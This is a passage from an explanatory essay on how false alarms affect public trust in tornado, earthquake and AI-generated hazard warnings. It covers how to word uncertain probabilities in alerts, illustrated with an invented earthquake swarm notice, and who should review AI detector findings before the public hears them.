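Casualty figures can reveal changes in behavior that are too small for most surveys to detect. Suppose half the people in a tornado's path take shelter and only the other half are in danger. If the share who shelter fell to 44%, deaths would rise by 12%, the bottom of Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey comparing 400 people in counties with high false-alarm ratios with 400 in counties with low ratios would probably miss a drop that small. Surveys also leave out people who died, whose decisions affect the casualty figures most.

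The official false alarm ratio is also a poor measure of what any one person has experienced. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* (the polygon is the warned area on the map) used survey data from Oklahoma after two tornado outbreaks in 2016. It found that people surprisingly often believed they were under a warning that was for somewhere else. If no tornado reaches them, they will remember a false alarm even though the National Weather Service never warned their area. Someone who was warned and learns that a tornado touched down two towns away may consider the warning correct, while the service counts it as false because the tornado was outside the warned area.

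The disagreement affects where forecasters should set their threshold. The invented weather office in the first section could warn of 24 tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 70%, or lower its threshold and warn of 30 with a ratio of 80%. If half of the public responds either way, the lower threshold is better, because it is equivalent to 15 warnings that everyone obeys, compared with 12 for the higher threshold. With the smaller of Trainor and colleagues' two effects, lowering the threshold reduces the response to 45% and the equivalent number is 13.5, still more than 12. With the larger effect, the response drops to 38% and the number is 11.4, slightly worse than keeping the higher threshold.

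Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from the casualty records, suggesting that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

### The road-salting experiment

In an experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms each person gets. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports such an experiment at the University of Washington, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. The analysis covered 354 students who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the low temperature and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of pretend money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost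 $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

Most groups also got advice from a computer program, which used a fixed threshold and no machine learning. For some groups, the program recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Some students saw the probability as well as the advice. The costs in the table are expected costs, calculated from the probability of freezing, so they don't depend on luck.

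| Program advises salting at | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students in the 10% threshold groups got nine more false alarms than those in the 20% groups. They trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. Those who weren't given the probability spent an average of $1,084 a night, the same as students who had no advice. But cutting false alarms by raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or costs. In the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research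 Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor to noncompliance with weather warnings."

Even the extra cost in the 10% groups may not come from distrust. The program's 11 additional recommendations were for nights with less than a 20% chance of freezing, when salting loses money on average, so students were right to ignore them. Following all the 10% advice would have cost about $43 a night more than following all the 20% advice, which is more than the actual difference between the two groups. The lower trust ratings and compliance are therefore better evidence of a cry wolf effect than the extra cost is.

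The benefit of giving the probability is easier to interpret, because at each threshold both groups got identical advice on identical nights. The students who also saw the probability spent $39 to $59 less per night, and at the 20% threshold they also followed the advice more. Someone who knows that the chance of freezing is 30% has no reason to see a mild night as a failed forecast. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, makes the related argument that compliance suffers most when people take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

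The experiment tested false alarm ratios only from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what happens when a ratio rises from 20% to 90%. The students were also risking pretend money in a computer lab, which is different from deciding whether to take their children to a basement during a real warning.

Timing may matter as much as the number of errors. In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc gave some students a run of poor forecasts followed by a run of good ones. Their trust did not recover when the forecasts improved.

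### Unnecessary earthquake alerts

On October 26, 2024, Israel's automatic earthquake warning system misclassified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the country's first public earthquake alert, and it came after a year of almost daily missile alerts. For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterward. The alert had gone to only part of the country, so they could compare people who received it with people who didn't, as in an experiment.

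Most people were still willing to follow earthquake alerts and tolerated false ones fairly well, though less well than false missile alerts. Perhaps people had learned the value of missile sirens during a year of real attacks, but had not yet seen the new earthquake alerts prove useful in an earthquake. The survey measured attitudes after a single false alert, so it can't show how people would behave after several.

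Bostrom and colleagues (2022) surveyed residents of California, Oregon and Washington about ShakeAlert and also found high tolerance for both false and missed alerts. Some people wanted an alert for any shaking they might feel. But California was then the only one of the three states that sent the alerts to phones statewide, and many participants had never heard of the system, so the participants were mostly predicting how they would react to something they had never experienced.

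A Massey University survey of 3,000 people in New Zealand found that most who received one of Google's phone-based earthquake alerts took no protective action. They waited, told other people or looked for more information, according to Scimex's *Very few people get to safety after hearing Google's earthquake warnings*. The researchers pointed to poor understanding of the alerts, not to false alarms. Many people were unsure who had sent them and whether they meant serious or light shaking. The researchers warned that this confusion could eventually make the system seem to be crying wolf.

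Reactions to an accurate alert suggest that people may resent a miss more than a false alarm. On April 23, 2025, Google's system alerted more than 16 million users to a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*). Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, collected 511 posts about the alerts from the social network X and used Google's language model Gemini to extract what each person had experienced and felt. Only 35 posts contained complaints about the system. Four were about the warning being too short, and the other 31 were from people who had expected an alert but not received one.

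Wang and colleagues also found that people trusted the system more if the alert came before the shaking. They concluded that users judge an alert's accuracy by whether it arrives in time. This result is less certain than the count of complaints. Only 30 posts showed both when the alert arrived and whether the person would trust the system in future. When the researchers checked Gemini's classifications, they found that most of the alerts it had labeled late had never arrived. Several of the researchers also work for Google, and people who post about an alert are not typical of those who receive one.

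*From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025), a poster on the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, reports the same pattern for another hazard. An evacuation alert sent by mistake to all of Los Angeles County had little effect on trust in the federal phone alert system. People who had to evacuate and got their alert late or not at all were the unhappiest.

### When false alarms do harm

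A single false alarm seems to do little lasting damage, but a long series of them without a real event can. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies downstream of a dam whose emergency alarm has repeatedly sounded by mistake. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds that "nobody's coming up," as he told the magazine Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. This is an anecdote about one town, but it describes actual behavior, which most of the surveys do not. Tornado warnings are usually false too, but tornadoes strike often enough to remind people why the warnings exist.

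The burden on recipients probably matters too, and Carnation's residents had to leave home every time. But LeClerc cites an analysis of past hurricane evacuations in which most people who had left unnecessarily were prepared to leave again. Trainor and colleagues also note that most earlier research on hurricanes and floods found no cry wolf effect. A heavy burden may therefore do most of its harm when people have to bear it repeatedly. None of these studies deliberately varied the burden to test this.

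An explanation helps people tell a reasonable warning from a careless one, a distinction that many of Trainor and colleagues' participants made without being asked. In research on driver warning systems, which LeClerc also cites, people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognize the cause. Ten months after the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California, residents received an earthquake alert that was actually a misplaced test message. The cancellation read only, "USGS ShakeAlert message cancelled. Investigating. If you protected yourself, well done." Residents couldn't tell from it whether an earthquake had happened. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the episode negatively affected people who had recently lived through real earthquakes.

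People also judge an alert by what they feel, and may well think it was correct if they feel even a light tremor afterward. In Israel, support for alerts remained strong even for earthquakes that people would feel but that would do no damage. If no shaking follows, people have nothing to confirm the alert, whether the earthquake never happened, as in Nevada, or was much too far away to feel, as it was for most people who got the Chengdu alert.

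By these standards, Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning of October 2026 was more harmful because almost nobody in Japan felt the earthquake. But the damage was limited because the mistake was very unusual, and because the agency withdrew the warning within minutes and later published the cause. A second warning of the same kind a few months later would probably do much more harm than the first.

### Trust in warnings from an AI

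These studies mostly concern warnings from human forecasters, or from automatic systems that the public may not think of as AI. People seem to trust AI less to begin with. The Met Office, the national weather service, surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% said they would be confident making weather-related decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, but only about 40% said so for possible AI forecasts (*UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*).

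Few of the participants can have knowingly used an AI forecast, so this low confidence is not a reaction to false alarms. Edward Pope, who led the research, called it "rational scepticism" in the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, and expected trust to take time to build. The survey also asked about the forecasting method in general, but a storm warning from a familiar weather service may keep most of that service's credibility even if an AI model produced the forecast.

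*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports behavioral experiments in which participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted them even more when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the one with the higher danger level, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people behave this way in a real emergency, an AI warning that overstates the danger could override an official message that the danger is low, while an AI that plays down an official warning would do less harm.

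People may also forgive an AI less readily than a person. *To Run or Not to Run* cites earlier research in which people judged AI failures more harshly than human errors when the stakes were high, because they had expected the AI to be more accurate. The paper's own online experiment studied this for disaster alerts, dividing 420 people into four groups by whether the alert came from an AI or a human and whether it contained a mistake.

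An online experiment of this kind can measure people's first reaction to an AI's mistake, but not how they behave after living with an AI system for years. None of these studies tests whether several false alarms make people slower to take shelter when they know an AI detected the tornado, or whether people blame the software or the agency that used it. It is also unclear whether one company's false alert makes people doubt another's alerts.

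People seem to accept false alarms more readily when the cause is explained, but engineers find it harder to explain why a neural network mistook noise for an earthquake than to trace a faulty power supply. A new system also tends to make many of its errors early, and LeClerc's students never regained their trust after a bad start. An agency would therefore do well to fix an AI detector's early mistakes before sending its alerts to the public.

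## How should the uncertainty be worded?

The students in the road-salting experiment made better decisions when they saw the probability, but they were deciding about frost, which is familiar and does limited damage. A notice about an earthquake swarm has to describe perhaps a 0.5% chance of disaster, and its readers may be frightened, busy or half asleep.

### What people do when a warning arrives

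*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, divides people's response to a warning into steps. A person hears the warning, understands it, believes it and accepts that it applies to them, then decides what to do and does it. Most people also look for confirmation. They repeat the steps each time they learn something new, according to *The social psychology of public response to warnings of a nuclear power plant accident* (Mileti and Peek, 2000).

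Checking a warning is sensible but takes time. When a false missile alert reached phones in Hawaii in January 2018, most residents checked it on social media or major news outlets, according to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. Officials took 38 minutes to confirm that it was false. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports that people are also less likely to start protecting themselves until their immediate family is together.

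According to *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012), people who have noticed and understood a warning weigh the threat, the actions open to them, and the people and organizations involved. Someone can fully believe in the danger and still do nothing because no action seems likely to help. If the warning is ambiguous, people may keep searching for information until it is too late to act. Lindell and Perry also report that panic is rare, and that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly.

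An earthquake early warning gives people only a few seconds, so better wording can do little. In *Effects of Disaster Literacy Factors on People's Reaction to the Earthquake Early Warning*, Ohtomo, Kimura and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 491 people in Japan who had received such a warning. Only 35% took physical action to protect themselves. Another 52% reacted without moving, for example by waiting for the shaking or looking for information, and 13% did nothing. People who had prepared for disasters, expected an earthquake or had a disaster victim in the family were more likely to act. The answers rely on memories of past earthquakes, and the survey can't show that preparing caused people to act. Because wording matters more when people have time to read, most of what follows is about notices that they have minutes or days to read.

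### Five parts of a message

Mileti and Sorensen recommend that every warning cover five things: who is sending it, what the hazard is and how it could hurt people, which places are in danger, how much time there is, and what to do. They argue that a warning of a major emergency need not be short, because a short message sends people on "an information scavenger hunt" among friends, neighbors and rumors.

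Later experiments support them. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for more information before acting. But *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the US phone alerts examined had all five parts, and that the source and the time were missing most often. Alerts of up to 360 characters were complete more often than those of up to 90.

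The five parts may not matter equally. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, showed people warnings about a wildfire or a chemical release that were either complete or missing one part. The effect of leaving out a part depended on which part it was and on the hazard. Most of this research concerns dangers that were already under way or close. A swarm notice is about something that probably won't happen, so the five parts are a sensible but untested checklist for it.

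The parts of a warning also have to agree with one another. Mileti and Peek give an example of inconsistency: telling people that a nuclear plant may release radioactive material but that they should not worry. Telling them to watch for further news instead would be consistent. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

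Mileti and Peek also recommend stating things with certainty, including that something is unknown. For example, "We cannot tell whether a larger earthquake will follow, and we recommend these precautions" is better than "There may potentially be some possibility of further activity" because it is definite about what is unknown and what people should do.

### Words and numbers

Words such as "possible" and "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. In *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies, mostly to advise weather forecasters. They found "it is possible" and "there is a chance" especially unhelpful because readers interpret them so differently. People often take "improbable" to mean a chance of about 1%, even when the writer means 10% to 20%.

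People also seem to read the same words as a higher probability when the event is more severe. Ripberger and colleagues give the example that someone who takes a "slight chance" of rain showers to mean 1% to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%. People tend to name the most extreme outcome when asked what *can* happen, and a more likely one when asked what *will* happen. So a forecaster who writes that waves "can reach 5 meters" may leave readers expecting 5 meters.

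Putting a number right next to the word reduces these misunderstandings. The review recommends changing "severe thunderstorms are possible this evening" to "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening." When people especially need to understand the probability, the number should come first or stand alone. When no number is available, "a low chance" is better than "a chance."

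These recommendations are more reliable than any figure for the probability that a word conveys. By the review's ratings, the studies of probability words were generally weak. The studies of numbers were better at establishing cause and effect, but their participants rarely represented the US population.

Numbers can still be ambiguous. Mileti and Peek note that some people treat a 50% chance as almost certain and others as fairly unlikely. Readers also need to know what the percentage refers to. In several studies, many people couldn't correctly explain a "30% chance of rain." But when one study offered the explanation that 30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area, the vast majority chose correctly.

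That explanation is easy to understand, but the raw share of simulations in an AI ensemble can be far from the actual chance, as the earlier storm example showed. A forecaster should correct the share first, then state the result as a frequency: "In past situations like this one, a destructive storm followed about 8% of the time."

People can also misread a probability that covers a period of time. Ripberger and colleagues cite two studies in which people given the chance of an event over a week thought it was more likely toward the end. After a large earthquake, aftershocks are more likely toward the start, so a weekly probability can lead people to delay precautions that would help most right away, unless the notice tells them not to wait.

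Most studies in the review found that people make better decisions when given simple probabilities than when told only that something will or won't happen. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, found a less favorable result when it compared ordinary warning maps, which mark one warned area, with maps shaded by probability. On average across three simulated warnings, the ordinary map led the 347 participants to think the tornado more likely and more severe, and made them more inclined to protect themselves.

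This doesn't necessarily make the ordinary map better, because a warning that made everyone take cover would get the best average score even if many of those people were in little danger. Fields suggests that the shaded map made people in the most dangerous area more concerned and people farther away less concerned, which is roughly the purpose of a probability map.

### A small chance and a large increase

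In the invented swarm used earlier, the weekly chance of a large earthquake has risen from 0.005% to 0.5%. A journalist could truthfully report that the danger is 100 times higher than usual without mentioning that a large earthquake is still unlikely. An official could truthfully reply that there is a 99.5% chance of no large earthquake that week, without mentioning the increase.

You can't tell how likely an event is from the relative increase alone. A hundredfold rise could leave it unlikely, or could take the chance from 0.5% to 50%, in which case evacuating the city would make sense. Reporting only the increase can do harm. In 1995, British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill and unwanted pregnancies rose.

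Giving only the small number misleads people in the other direction. Most people don't know the usual chance of a large earthquake, so they will probably compare 0.5% with percentages they know, such as a chance of rain, and treat it as zero. Yet in the cost-loss example, 0.5% was enough to justify sleeping away from a weak building. Officials should therefore give both probabilities, as Japan did in its notice of April 2026.

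Ripberger and colleagues recommend percentages for most purposes but warn that people are especially likely to misinterpret them for rare events. Writing "1 in 200" instead of "0.5%" avoids the decimal point but may sound more alarming. In several studies, people judged a risk to be greater when they read it as "1 in" some number than as an equivalent fraction with a larger numerator, such as "5 in 1,000". Giving both the percentage and the fraction is a reasonable compromise.

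An agency could also express the increase as time. At 0.005% a week, the risk takes 100 ordinary weeks to add up to 0.5%, so the agency could tell residents, "This week carries about as much earthquake danger as two normal years." That wording includes the increase without making an earthquake sound likely, since most people have lived through many two-year periods without one. None of the studies above tested it, so an agency should try it out before using it.

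### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Most evidence suggests that probabilities help people use forecasts, although some forecasters fear that they will confuse people and prefer to give one definite forecast. Nearly all the studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed on this question found that people who saw a probability made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better. People also assume that a forecast is uncertain even when it doesn't mention uncertainty.

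According to the same review, general disclaimers such as "it is impossible to ever know for sure what will happen" can lower trust. This is probably because they make the forecast seem weaker without helping anyone decide what to do. A range such as "between 0.2% and 1%" also admits uncertainty, but readers can use it because both ends are far above the usual 0.005% and far below an even chance.

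*Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, a review of studies on climate information, found that people understood uncertain findings better when the text explained why they were uncertain and gave both a lower and an upper number for ranges. For an earthquake swarm, the text could explain that few swarms in the region have led to a large earthquake, so scientists have little to base an estimate on.

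It is less clear how far these results apply to a swarm. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* examined earlier reviews of risk communication and found that most were about health and that studies from North America and Europe dominated. Ripberger and colleagues list decisions about unlikely but catastrophic events among the priorities for new research. There is good evidence that telling people about a 30% chance of a thunderstorm doesn't damage trust, but much less evidence about the effect of telling them about a 0.5% chance of an earthquake that could kill hundreds.

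Hiding the uncertainty also has risks. Mileti and Peek report that people who suspect they aren't getting the whole truth may stop believing later messages from the same source.

### "No evidence of danger"

An official who says there is "no evidence of danger" may mean that someone looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody was able to look. In either case, listeners may take the phrase as evidence that they are safe.

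How much comfort a silent detector should give depends on its hit rate. If h is the hit rate and f the share of ordinary weeks that the detector wrongly flags, Bayes' rule gives

odds of an earthquake after silence = odds before it × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

If f is 1%, silence from a detector with a 90% hit rate cuts the odds to about a tenth of their previous value. If broken stations reduce the hit rate to 20%, silence lowers the odds by only about a fifth. If nobody has measured the hit rate, as is usual for large earthquakes, nobody knows how much silence should lower the odds.

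A statement about a negative result should therefore include what the software did and did not check. "Our software found no unusual activity" could become "Our software found no unusual activity at 7 of our 12 stations. The other 5 are offline, including both stations on the coast. Many large earthquakes come without warning signs, so keep taking your usual precautions."

"A large earthquake is unlikely" and "there is a small chance of a large earthquake" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to the earthquake not happening and the second to it happening. Ripberger and colleagues say that neither form is always best. For a notice about raised danger, the second is safer because the reader is meant to act on the small chance. Adding "so there is no danger," as an official did at L'Aquila, presents a low probability as a guarantee of safety.

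Every notice also needs to give the time of the next update. Otherwise residents can't tell whether silence means the danger has passed, nothing has changed or the office has closed. People are willing to keep checking. After Mount St. Helens in Washington State became active in 1980, most residents of the area listened to the radio at least four times a day for weeks, according to Mileti and Peek.

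### What the Common Alerting Protocol can carry

Phones, sirens, broadcasters and websites often receive an alert as structured data before anyone sees it as text. The Common Alerting Protocol is the international format for this data. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the standards organization that maintains it, defines the fields that a message must contain. Three of them are particularly important for an uncertain finding:

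- **Status** can be "Actual," "Exercise," "System," "Test" or "Draft." Recipients should act only on "Actual" messages, apart from participants in an exercise.
- **Message type** can be "Alert" for a first message, "Update" for one that replaces an earlier message, or "Cancel." Two further values let systems acknowledge or reject messages.
- **Certainty** can be "Observed," "Likely" (above about 50%), "Possible" (up to about 50%), "Unlikely" (about 0) or "Unknown."

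A 0.5% chance fits badly into the certainty field. "Possible" also covers a 40% chance, and "Unlikely" is for events that the sender doesn't expect, with a probability of about zero. "Possible" is the better choice because "Unlikely" could falsely reassure people, but the text must then give the 0.5% figure.

The certainty value applies to the event named in the message. During an earthquake swarm, the correct value is "Observed" if the named event is "earthquake swarm," but "Possible" if it is "large earthquake." The sender should write out the full name of the event, because a website that displays only "Earthquake: Observed" would turn a correct message into a false alarm.

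| Part of an AI finding | Where it can go | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The message is real, not a test | Status | None |
| It corrects or withdraws an earlier message | Message type | The reason has to go in the text |
| The chance is 0.5% | Certainty | "Possible" covers everything up to about 50% |
| The usual chance is 0.005% | Text, or an optional extra parameter | Other systems may not recognize the parameter |
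| Which program made the finding | Source | Optional |
| A seismologist has checked it | Text | No standard field |
| Some stations were offline | Text | No standard field |
| When the next update comes | Text | The expiry field gives only the end of the message's validity |

The standard's example of an earthquake message mentions a seismologist's review only in brackets at the end of the description, so software can't reliably use it to separate checked findings from unchecked ones. An agency could add its own parameter, such as "HumanReview: yes," and agree on its meaning with the companies that receive its alerts.

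Once an agency decides to publish an uncertain AI finding, the message's status is "Actual," however low the probability. The uncertainty goes in the certainty field and the text. "Draft" means that a message is not ready for anyone to act on, so it doesn't fit a published finding, even one that nobody has checked.

"Cancel" is also easy to misuse. It suits an alert for an earthquake that never happened. A swarm notice that ends after a quiet week was not a mistake, so the agency should send an "Update" with the new probability. If it cancels the notice, residents may conclude that there was never any danger or that none remains.

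A message in this format may not reach phones. US rules for phone alerts about imminent threats allow only threats rated "Observed" or "Likely," which rules out a notice about a 0.5% chance. This is sensible, because the alerts' loud tone is meant to make people act at once. A graded notice can go to websites, apps, broadcasters and local officials instead.

### One swarm, three messages

Suppose a swarm has been shaking the invented town of Norvale for ten days. A machine-learning detector has found about 400 small earthquakes, and seismologists have checked the 30 largest. A statistical clustering model, which uses no machine learning, puts the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the next week at 0.5%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 1%. The usual weekly chance is 0.005%. An alarmist message might read:

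> AI has detected warning signs of a major earthquake near Norvale. The danger is 100 times higher than normal. A devastating earthquake could strike at any moment. Residents should prepare for the worst.

A falsely reassuring message could use the same data:

> Small earthquakes are common in the Norvale area. Scientists have found no evidence that a major earthquake is coming, and one remains unlikely. There is no cause for concern. We are monitoring the situation and will tell residents if anything changes.

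Most of these statements are literally true. A large earthquake could strike Norvale at any moment, as it could in any other week, and scientists indeed have no evidence that one is coming. A sound message needs more words:

> **From the Regional Seismic Office and Norvale Civil Protection, Tuesday, 6 p.m.**
>
> There is about a 0.5% chance (1 in 200) of a large earthquake within 20 miles of Norvale in the next seven days, compared with about 0.005% (1 in 20,000) in a normal week. A large earthquake is much more likely than usual, but it will probably not happen. If it does, it could bring down weak buildings. The chance is higher because of a swarm of small earthquakes that began ten days ago. Our software has found about 400, and seismologists have checked the 30 largest. Nobody can tell whether a larger one will follow. Our estimates range from 0.2% to 1%, because few swarms here have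 led to a large earthquake. Two of our 12 stations are offline, so we may be missing some small earthquakes north of the town. If your home is an unreinforced brick or stone building, or has new cracks, sleep somewhere safer this week if you can, starting tonight. Everyone should move heavy objects away from beds and keep shoes and a flashlight within reach. If you feel shaking, drop, cover your head and hold on. We are not asking people to leave Norvale. We will publish the next update at 6 p.m. tomorrow, or sooner if the estimate changes. If the small earthquakes stop before then, keep following this advice.

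The table gives the reasons for the changes.

| Wording to avoid | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has detected warning signs" | The software found small earthquakes, and people checked the largest | The software detected a swarm, not a coming earthquake |
| "100 times higher than normal" | 0.5% this week, 0.005% in a normal week | The increase alone makes the earthquake sound likely |
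| "could strike at any moment" | "in the next seven days" | The original is true every day and gives no period |
| "prepare for the worst" | Particular precautions, with separate advice for weak buildings | People need to know what to do and whether it applies to them |
| "Small earthquakes are common" | The chance is higher than usual because of the swarm | The original is true but hides the change in risk |
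| "no evidence that a major earthquake is coming" | "Nobody can tell whether a larger one will follow" | Listeners may take the original as evidence of safety |
| "unlikely," "no cause for concern" | "much more likely than usual, but it will probably not happen" | A low chance can still justify cheap precautions |
| "will inform residents of any change" | An update at 6 p.m. tomorrow | Silence would otherwise seem to mean that all is well |

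The advice matches the results of the cost-loss example at 0.5%. Saying explicitly that nobody needs to leave also prevents some unnecessary departures like those at Three Mile Island.

Some apps and message services will show only the headline, which OASIS suggests keeping to about 160 characters. The essential parts fit in that length: "0.5% chance of a large earthquake near Norvale this week, up from 0.005%. If your building is weak, sleep elsewhere if you can." In the full notice, the protocol's status field would be "Actual," the message type "Alert," the event "possible large earthquake," the certainty "Possible" and the response type "Prepare."

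Nobody has tested this message on the public. An agency with a similar draft could test it cheaply in a quiet period by having a few hundred residents read it, then asking how likely they think the earthquake is and what they would do that night. If many say that there is no danger or that they would leave town, the wording needs more work.

Suppose a week later the tremors have become rarer and the chance of a large earthquake has fallen to 0.1%. Ripberger and colleagues note that people worry less about a "moderate" risk when it has come down from "high" than when it has gone up from "low." Residents who read only that the danger has decreased may therefore think it is over, although it is still 20 times the usual level. Mileti and Sorensen advise repeating what the last message said and explaining what has changed and why. The update could begin: "Last Tuesday we put the chance of a large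 earthquake within a week at 0.5%. It is now about 0.1%, because there have been fewer small earthquakes. That is still higher than the normal 0.005%, so keep your shoes and flashlight by the bed."

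## Who should hear an AI finding first, and who decides?

Before anyone wrote the notice for Norvale, the detector's operators could have sent its finding straight to residents' phones, sent it to the seismologist on duty, or published it for anyone to examine. The best choice depends mostly on how much protection people lose while someone checks the finding.

### Three routes for a finding

Only the direct route is fast enough to warn people of earthquake shaking. People still decide, but they do so in advance, when they choose the magnitude, area and automatic checks that will trigger an alert.

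A duty scientist can add information the software lacks, such as that a technician replaced a sensor that morning. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center also reviewed an AI finding before issuing their own forecast during Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. Google's experimental ensemble had produced up to 50 forecasts of the storm, and a large share showed it reaching Category 5, according to *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union. The forecasters considered this result alongside physics-based models.

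Open publication lets outside scientists find errors that a small office might miss. Judith Hubbard and Kyle Bradley could trace the supposed two-hour GPS precursor to shared noise because they had access to the records. Open publication also makes a danger harder to conceal. A published probability would have given people in L'Aquila something to compare with the assurance that "there is no danger." But publishing data does not make anyone responsible for telling residents what to do.

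The cost-loss rule can show when a check is worth the wait. Suppose a share q of a detector's findings are real, and a reviewer stops a share r of the false ones. C is again the cost of acting on a warning, and L is the loss that an immediate warning would prevent. If the delay uses up a share d of that benefit, the review pays when

(1 − q) × r × C > q × d × L

The left side is the average cost of the false alarms avoided, and the right side is the average protection lost. If half of the findings are real and the reviewer stops 90% of the false ones, the review is worthwhile when d is less than 0.9 × C/L. For the evacuation in the earlier example, with a C/L of 4.7%, the delay must reduce the benefit by less than about 4%. For ducking under a desk, with a C/L of 1%, the limit is 0.9%, and a delay of even a few seconds would exceed it by far. The review is less worthwhile if the reviewer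 sometimes rejects real findings.

| Finding | Time for review | Who hears first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking has begun | None | People near the epicenter | The operators, when they set the thresholds |
| A tsunami is possible | A few minutes | Duty scientist | The warning center issues the message; civil authorities order evacuations |
| An AI weather model shows an outlier | Hours to days | Duty forecaster | The weather service issues the warning; civil authorities order evacuations |
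| A swarm has begun | Minutes for simple advice, days for the rest | Duty seismologist | Scientists give the probability; civil authorities choose the precautions |
| Someone proposes a new precursor | Months or years | Other scientists, through open publication | Nobody should base a warning on it until it has passed tests |

The division of work for swarms follows the lesson from L'Aquila that scientists should advise and civil authorities should decide.

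### What reviewers catch and miss

Some of the best measurements of human review come from the seismic network that monitors the nuclear test ban. Software there produces a first list of events, which experts then check. In the data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), the experts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events. The study treats the experts' list as correct, so this figure can't show how often they rejected a real event.

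The experts can use the stations that recorded nothing, which the software ignores when it forms an event. Suppose an earthquake of the reported size would register at any nearby station 80% of the time. If three nearby stations recorded nothing, the odds that the event is real fall to 0.8% (0.2³) of their previous value. This assumes that all three stations were working and that each would miss an earthquake independently of the others, so a reviewer has to know which ones were offline. The researchers want to build the experts' reasoning into the software so that it removes most false events before a person sees them.

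Reviewers also miss real events. *International Data Centre* (2012) describes a trial of a more sensitive detector for the same network. The detector compares new signals with recordings of past events and uses no machine learning. It produced about 5,000 candidates, far more than the analysts had time to review. They checked 109 and found 38 real events that were missing from the expert-reviewed list and 17 that were already on it. Most were small. The analysts chose which groups of candidates to check, so the proportions may be different for the rest.

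Machine learning increases this workload. *Machine learning event detection workflows in practice* (2022) compared two machine learning systems with manual analysis of the aftershocks of the 2019 earthquake at Durrës, Albania. One system found about five times as many events as the manual analysis, and the other about 16 times as many. In a less strictly filtered version of the catalogs, the manual catalog had 270 events and the larger automatic one had 5,548. If each event takes five minutes to review, the manual catalog would take about 23 hours and the automatic one about 460.

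The Durrës study also found that the systems were at least as reliable as a single analyst on individual events, so checking all 5,548 events by hand would add little. The duty scientist's time is better spent on the few findings that could change a decision, such as the largest earthquakes or a sharp rise in the swarm's probability above a preset level. The software can combine the rest into one report.

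A reviewer may also agree with the software too readily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this tendency, called automation bias, leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. The report's examples come from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, so the bias may be stronger or weaker in an earthquake or weather center.

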